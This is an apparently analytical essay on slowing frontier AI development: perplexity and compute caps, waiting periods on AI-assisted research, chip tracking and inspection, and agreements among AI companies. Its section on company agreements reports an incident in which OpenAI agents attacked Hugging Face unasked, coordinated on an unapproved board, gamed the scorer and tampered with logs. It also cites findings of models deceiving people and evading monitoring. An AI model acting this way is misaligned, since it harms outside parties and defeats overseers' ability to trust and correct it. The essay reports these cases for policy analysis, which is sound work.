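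There may be little time to reach an agreement. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's choice of test data distorts this comparison, since newer models train on more code.

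Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute. A compute cap would miss those gains, while a limit on loss would catch them if they occur in pretraining. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has also kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

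### Why a limit on perplexity is not enough

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious drawback is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

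| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured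 loss on code or on web text, which makes Ord's worry somewhat less pressing.

A cap on perplexity would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress at best. For a company whose progress has recently doubled in speed, that would only restore the old pace. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. The cap could slow progress less than estimated, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into everything else. It could also slow progress more, because reinforcement learning might run out of easy gains without better models to start from.

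Developers can also change a model's perplexity without changing much else about the model. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model. A company near the limit would look for subtler tricks. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, though a company could easily game it by deliberately doing badly on a particular test set.

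A perplexity score can mislead even when it is reported honestly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 60 percent nine times out of ten and 0.1 percent the tenth time. Another always gives the correct token 40 percent and some wrong token 50 percent. The first model's top guess is right nine times out of ten and the second's never is. Yet the second has the lower loss, 0.92 against 1.15, and so the better perplexity, because loss rises steeply when a model gives the correct token a very low probability. Real models rarely differ this much, but a legal limit might have to distinguish between losses of 0.70 and 0.69.

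Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a file, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff said in reply to Davidmanheim's objection that adjusting for it was not hard. But each company also tests on its own private code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. A common test would need text that no company had trained on, and someone outside the companies would have to keep it secret.

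Kaplan also warns that if a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects this to Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. A perplexity limit could therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the riskier part. Companies could also work on better training methods while waiting for the limit to rise, then make a sudden jump when it did.

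Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability after all training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That seems right, though a rule with several measures is harder to negotiate and leaves more room for legal disputes. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Perplexity would be useful as an early warning among companies that want to keep an agreement, but it is a poor choice for the only limit on a company that doesn't.

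### How fast AI may improve AI

A third approach would let models become as capable as their developers can make them but slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes such a speed limit among the principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has begun a small version, under which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

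The effect depends on how quickly one model would otherwise follow another. If a developer takes T days to go from one model to the next, a wait of W days reduces its speed to no less than

T / (T + W)

of what it was. With 60 days between models, a 14-day wait leaves at least 81 percent of the old speed and a 90-day wait at least 40 percent. If recursive self-improvement cut the interval to 10 days, those figures would be 42 and 10 percent. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models could go on doing research during the wait.

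A fixed wait therefore has little effect now but would have much more if progress accelerated sharply, which is when people would most need it. If each model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however good the models became. But the rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach dangerous levels. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and it is hard to see safety research achieving much in that time. Six 90-day waits would add nearly a year and a half. Amodei calls the present wait a first small step and an experiment, so this is a stronger objection to the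 length of the wait than to the method.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum names of Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, consider several ways to define such a limit. Under a lag, researchers may only use models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than models of that age. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research. A freeze stops the loop more firmly, but somebody has to measure the level, which brings back the problems with perplexity.

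Either rule could cover only a developer's internal use, or use by outside customers as well. If it covered only internal use, a rival that bought access to the new model could use it for AI research while the developer waited.

The main alternative is to limit the computing used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip hours and purpose of every job. An agreement would cap the share of computing used for "capabilities R&D", or research that makes models more capable. In the example accompanying the AI Futures Project's text of the plan (Larsen and Dean, 2026), this share falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company could therefore keep earning money from its chips, which would be harder under a pause in training.

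Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cut from 64 to 15 percent leaves about a quarter of the computing. In Cotra's simple model, methods would then improve about half as fast (the square root of a quarter), or about a quarter as fast if the cap also covered the computing used to run AI researchers.

But a cap set as a share of a company's computing rises as the total grows. If the total doubled every nine months, the capped research would be back to its original amount of computing after about 19 months. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up something more durable.

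Lifland and Dean think the cap is about as good as a lag or slightly better. Ideally they would have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag matters more later. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also ranks compute caps first and lags second. He objects to limits on the models themselves because developers would keep discovering better methods while the limits were in place, and if China stole all of those methods, the agreement would probably collapse.

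All these rules depend on distinguishing capabilities research from other work, which is hard to do. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning helps to monitor that model, but can also help train a better one. Engineers who use a new model to speed up the software that serves customers also speed up future experiments. A company could therefore label much of its research "safety" with some justification. And as Lifland argues, a developer could do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips, so even a simple waiting period would require records of how the developer used all its computing power.

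### Release, use and physical growth

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sets out the usual approach to limiting releases. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, much as aircraft are. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism, since a government able to block any model could punish companies it disliked.

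Such tests could keep a dangerous model away from criminals and careless customers, but they have two weaknesses as a way to stop one region from outgrowing the rest. First, a compute threshold decides which models need testing, so better algorithms weaken this rule too. Second, like the European and Chinese rules, the tests would mostly miss models that developers kept in-house, unless the law treated internal use as deployment.

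Licences for high-risk uses would fill part of that gap, because they apply to the activity regardless of who owns the model. A regulator might let AI run a power grid or a chemical plant only if the operator had shown that people could take over. Amodei suggests something similar for autonomous weapons, which he thinks should have to respond to court orders and senior human overseers. But licensing deals with one use at a time, so a country could license ten thousand robot factories, each safe on its own, and still have an industrial explosion.

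None of the proposals described so far limits the number of robots, the supply of power or the spread of AI-run factories. This is a serious gap, because runaway physical growth is a large part of what other countries have to fear. A cap on robots would need the same sort of detail as the supplements to Dean and Larsen's plan, which cover loopholes, auditing and the definition of capabilities research. The companies' plans contain almost nothing that a negotiator could start from.

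The growth models at least suggest what to count. For robots, a limit on the growth rate makes more sense than a fixed cap on their number, which would be too high at first and too low later. A limit of 19 percent a year would let each country double its stock of robots and other automated machinery every four years. At that pace, the fast-growing region in the earlier example would have 41 percent of world output after five years instead of 90 percent. If every country grew at the limit, their shares of world output would stay the same.

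However, the negotiators would have to define "robot". A limit on humanoids would encourage countries to build robot arms, driverless excavators and fully automated production lines instead. Limiting a scarce component, such as rare-earth magnets, might be easier and would restrict many kinds of machine, though engineers would respond by designing motors that don't need them.

Electricity is harder to do without. Robots, data centres and factories all use it, and power companies already measure it. But a limit on new power stations would hardly restrain the robot fleet at first, because rich countries already have so much power. The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts on average, and a tenth of that would run 100 million robots at 500 watts each, though the factories that built the robots would also need power.

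Like a compute cap, a power cap would become less effective as machines became more efficient. If power could grow by 10 percent a year and output per kilowatt-hour rose by 20 percent a year, output would grow by 32 percent a year and double every two and a half years. Poor countries could also reasonably object that the same cap would limit their refrigerators and hospitals. They might accept a limit per person, but the most populous countries could then build the largest robot industries.

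Another option is to confine fully automated industry to zones with agreed borders and require human workers everywhere else. This would create the kind of deliberate bottleneck that Erdil and Besiroglu suggested, because the tasks left to people would limit output however many robots there were. A country could cheat by paying people to press an approval button, so the rule would have to name jobs that take substantial time, such as inspecting a site before construction starts. A small zone could also defeat the purpose by exporting robots to the rest of the country, unless the agreement counted its output as well as its area.

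A large advantage of limits on physical growth is that they would not have to be ready as soon as the others. Recursive self-improvement might take months, but a country that had secretly trained superhuman AI would still need years to build power stations. However, armed forces would want exemptions for their own factories, and those exemptions would exclude the production that rivals fear most from the agreement. Limits on factories also would not stop a country from using superhuman AI to break into its rivals' networks, because that requires no new factories.

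## How each side could check that the others comply

A limit that nobody can check would do little to reduce the pressure to race. Most plans for verifying compliance focus on AI chips because inspectors can count them, and thousands of them in one place need a lot of power and cooling, which makes them hard to hide. Algorithms are harder to track because someone can carry one out of a building on a drive. Electricity has too many ordinary uses for power consumption to be strong evidence by itself.

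AI chips also come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. China has a growing chip industry of its own, so any serious agreement would need inspectors there too.

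MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most detailed treaty text. It would put the United States and China in joint charge, ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and require inspectors' approval for those above 10^22.

### From the factory to the data centre

Under the draft, tracking begins when a factory makes the processor and memory, and continues through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Inspectors thus learn how many chips exist and can compare every later count with that total. Any plant they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.

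Countries must announce each chip transfer 14 days ahead, and inspectors may watch it. Shipping papers show who is supposed to have the chip, but they are weak evidence of who does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives document checks its lowest rating for effectiveness, because people can forge papers and because many chips pass through a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user.

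Once the treaty took effect, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers with the register to confirm that the chips are where they should be, provided the chips are real. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors replica servers that didn't work but carried the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

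A real chip in the right rack may still be running forbidden work. The operator has to declare what it is running, and inspectors have to test that declaration, which is much harder than counting chips. A broken chip stays in the inventory until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise a country could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

### How small a cluster matters

The threshold of 16 chips follows from the cap on training. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. The number of chip-days needed to reach the cap is therefore

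10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

A thousand chips would take 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and chips running at 50 percent of top speed.

Suppose an agreement aims to make a forbidden run on unregistered chips last at least T days. It then has to cover every cluster larger than

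n = 29,000 / T

For a delay of two years, the registration threshold n is about 40 chips, or 16 on the faster assumptions. If the cap were raised to 10^27 FLOP, which takes 29 million chip-days to reach, the same delay would only require registering clusters above about 40,000 chips.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
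| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling equipment resembles a hospital's |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Two servers |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts. They base this on one open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

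On these numbers, a cap at 10^27 would be far easier to verify than one at 10^24, because the relevant sites would be big enough to see from space. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the cap at 10^27. But that is a hundred times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

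As algorithms improve, the registration threshold has to fall along with the cap. If they improve threefold each year, a 16-chip threshold would fall below one chip after three years, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips. The 40,000-chip threshold would fall to about 1,500, and satellites would probably miss a cluster that small. This is a major reason the draft also bans research into better training methods.

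### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether declared work is what the operator claims, whether that work obeys the rules, whether known chips are doing undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared chips. A cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

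Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them (network taps and sensors for things like power), and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think the layers that depend on people are the most readily available, and expect that until substantial research has been done, a determined country could get round the technical ones. Their claims cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which by the arithmetic above is closer to 10^25 FLOP than to MIRI's cap.

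*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Five years from when governments begin that effort is a long time, given forecasts of superhuman AI before 2028.

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
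| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | In use for export controls | Slow, costly, open to staging |
| Chip register | Where every chip should be | Sales records exist; a shared register doesn't | Forged papers, resale |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | About a year away | Misses chips in storage |
| Satellites and power data | Where large sites are | In use | Poor below about 10 megawatts |
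| Network taps and sensors | Whether activity fits the declaration | Designs; months to years away | Unsolved technical problems |
| Chips that attest to their workload | Which program ran | Early versions on sale; stronger ones years away | Rivals may not trust the chip maker |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Usable now | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | In use | Hard to prove to others |
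| Neutral data centre for tests | Whether secret data obeys the rules | Idea | Both sides must trust the building |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Timings from several servers in different places narrow down the location. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the key. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and cheap, and would send human inspectors when the timings look odd.

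To test a declared training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The operator saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks an interval at random, reruns the declared code on the declared data from the start of that interval, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the intervals are falsified, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). However, identical programs can give slightly different results on different machines, and a dishonest operator could design data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both as problems that still need research.

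An accurate record of one run doesn't rule out a second run on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done, which they estimate from power use. In a big data centre, even a small error in this estimate could hide a lot of undeclared work. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips is off by 10 percent, the hidden work could equal that of 10,000 chips, which can perform 10^24 FLOP in three days. With a 1 percent error, the hidden work could still reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

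Where inspectors can't be sure what chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off, so inspectors only have to confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this cruder method as a reliable last resort. It makes a total halt easier to verify than a partial slowdown, which is a problem for proposals to pace AI development. Dean and Larsen's cap on capabilities research, for example, would let most of the chips keep running, and rival governments have no proven way to check what kind of research each other's companies are doing.

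### Protecting secrets from inspectors

A model's files and training methods are worth stealing, so any inspector could be a spy. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a site, but they could still remember useful ideas they learned there.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to test secret data without showing it to anyone. Devices in the data centre's network compute a short fingerprint of the traffic that passes through them. The operator hands over the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match the data if anyone changed it. When inspectors want to check a piece of work, the operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprint, run the inspectors' tests, which can also stay secret, and release only the verdict.

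The devices have to be simple enough for both sides to trust. No one can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector could not be sure that an American-designed chip was reporting accurately. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices with older, simpler chips that the two sides could test or even manufacture together. They think focused work might produce these within several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need a device on every chip.

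Military computing is harder to check. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automation and less access for foreigners. Armed forces would hardly accept stricter inspections, but these are the data centres that rivals would most want to see.

### Chips that nobody declares

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could identify the companies that owned 15.7 million of them but had found the buildings for only 15 percent, partly because it looked only for large sites. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would reach 10^27 FLOP in a month. A site that drew a gigawatt would be hard to hide, and the missing chips surely belong to many owners, but they could still supply smaller secret clusters. Scher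 and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A hidden stock of AI chips can't grow if inspectors track all new production, and the chips usually last only a few years. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips could do as much after two years as 90,000 could have done at the start.

Reports from insiders are probably the best way to find such sites. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 99 percent if 1,000 people are involved but less than 10 percent if only 20 are, and a government would pick those 20 for their loyalty. Rewards could make reporting more likely. The American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2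 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

Under the draft treaty, the council can respond to a tip by ordering a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. The country then has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime inspectors may watch it and search vehicles leaving it. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both have to agree to an inspection, so each could block inspections of its own territory, where the other would most want to look. This seems a serious flaw, although a refusal would itself raise suspicion.

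The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this provision, gives the suspected country no such veto. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. The convention has worked well at declared sites, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that members have declared. But Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever demanded a short-notice inspection. Members have had reasons for suspicion. Syria, for example, joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Members are probably reluctant partly because an accuser has to reveal some of what it knows and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.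 An AI agreement would face the same problem, and the evidence would be much easier to move or delete.

### Research, and models that are already running

Finding better algorithms takes much less computing than training a large model. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the draft's registration threshold, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips. If they tried to use registered ones, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an unfamiliar method.

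Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, several of which depend on few people being able to do that research. Scher puts the number somewhere in the tens of thousands, few enough to interview. Making the research a crime would also deter most of them, and Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. This reasoning gets weaker as AI takes over the work, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers, leaving fewer people who could report it.

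Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, chips that trained a model together had to exchange far more data than chips that answered users' questions. Slower cables between chips would therefore prevent large training runs without affecting most services. Training and inference are already becoming harder to tell apart, because much of reinforcement learning consists of a model producing answers, as in inference. Developers are also looking for ways to train across distant sites with less communication. The draft would ban that research because it could make limits on cable speed less effective.

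Telling the two apart would no longer be enough. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to help create superintelligence just by running. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic suggest this is no longer true. An agreement signed now would therefore have to control what existing models work on. Software could scan prompts and answers for forbidden research, much as companies already scan for attempts to make weapons, but users could disguise the work. The scans would also miss any copy running on undeclared chips.

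### Whether factories and mines would be easier to watch

An industrial explosion should be much harder to hide than a training run, because mines, power stations and transmission lines are visible from orbit and take years to build. Inspectors would also have more time to detect it. An economy that doubles every year grows by 19 percent in three months, so finding out three months late would be bad but not disastrous. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete three training runs at the draft's cap in that time.

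Counting robots would be harder. A hundred million of them might use a tenth of American electricity, which would show up in national statistics but could be mistaken for demand from new data centres. From above, an automated factory looks much like a staffed one, except that its car park is empty. Inspectors could count what leaves the factory gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at each other's former missile plants. They could also track rare-earth magnets, which come from almost as few suppliers as AI chips do.

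Hardly anyone has worked on how to verify limits on robots. The measures in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are about computing, and the only factories that would be inspected are chip plants. Inspectors who counted robots would also learn little about what the robots could do, because new software might turn a fleet of delivery drones into weapons overnight. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states would have only a limited ability to verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons.

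## Agreements among AI companies

AI companies began talking seriously about slowing down together after an accident at OpenAI. For about a week in July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a standard test of hacking skill, with each agent in its own sandbox. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and many attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, although nobody had asked them to.

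Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved to coordinate it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

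*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the investigators found roughly 700 attackers, compared with one or two in earlier accounts, and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The damage was small, but separate copies of a model, with no approved way to communicate, had organised a campaign against an outside company just to pass a test. The agents were still in testing, so a rule about when companies may release models would not have prevented the attack.

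### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that recursive self-improvement has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer, and the second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is speculative, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that such agents become more dangerous as they become more capable. He says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

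His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
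3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. This is the only binding step, and it applies only to Anthropic, though Amodei also wants governments to require it of the other companies. He says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training.

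Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

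Amodei also wants the slowdown to preserve the American lead, which limits how much time the democracies can gain by themselves. A developer with a three-month lead could stop for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way it loses three months of progress, so the delay equals the lead. With a lead of three to six months, the democracies could therefore delay critical capabilities by three to six months before China caught up, well short of a year or two. They could gain more time if Chinese developers relied on copying American models and slowed down with them, or if export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, widened the lead. Otherwise, most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, the step AI companies can influence least.

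### What the other companies endorsed

The essay came at the end of a bad week for the industry. On Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. On Friday, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on monitoring and alignment (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Asked why he did not get the heads of the leading companies into a room to make a plan, he said he thought that would happen.

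The next day, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed with Amodei. The fourth lab was Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs.

They had endorsed a direction but settled no terms. Oreskovic notes that it was unclear whether a pact would mean a slowdown or a complete stop to some kinds of work, and how anyone would monitor it. Altman had told his staff that week he did not know whether all the other labs would agree.

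Public statements like these may make each company a little more confident that the others would slow down, but they are weak evidence, because a company that intended to keep racing could say the same things. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence, such as letting outsiders watch its work or, as OpenAI decided to do in September, stopping the training and testing of its most capable models. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI had also committed to embedded evaluators by 16 September, though some other technology executives resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

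At the end of September Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. In its leaked prospectus, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion.

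### The White House Accord

The only document that all these companies have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up when they train or deploy frontier models:

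| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers of the model | Monitor its capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
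| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no legal force for now, but it leaves open whether its measures will become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

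None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or use them to automate its research. In November, Amodei described the Accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. This gives the Accord too much credit, because an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the third layer but would probably miss a model that the company built and used between visits.

The layers still address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, those warnings should have reached an independent board committee, but directors who ignored them would face no penalty.

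### Whether embedded evaluators can hold a company to its word

Embedded evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. They are currently the most practical check on models that a company keeps for its own research. They also address the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their best systems. In his second essay, in November, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

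Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responds that bank supervisors are backed by state power and the threat of heavy fines, which the evaluators lack. Without these, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators paid the same would probably get the money from people with a stake in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

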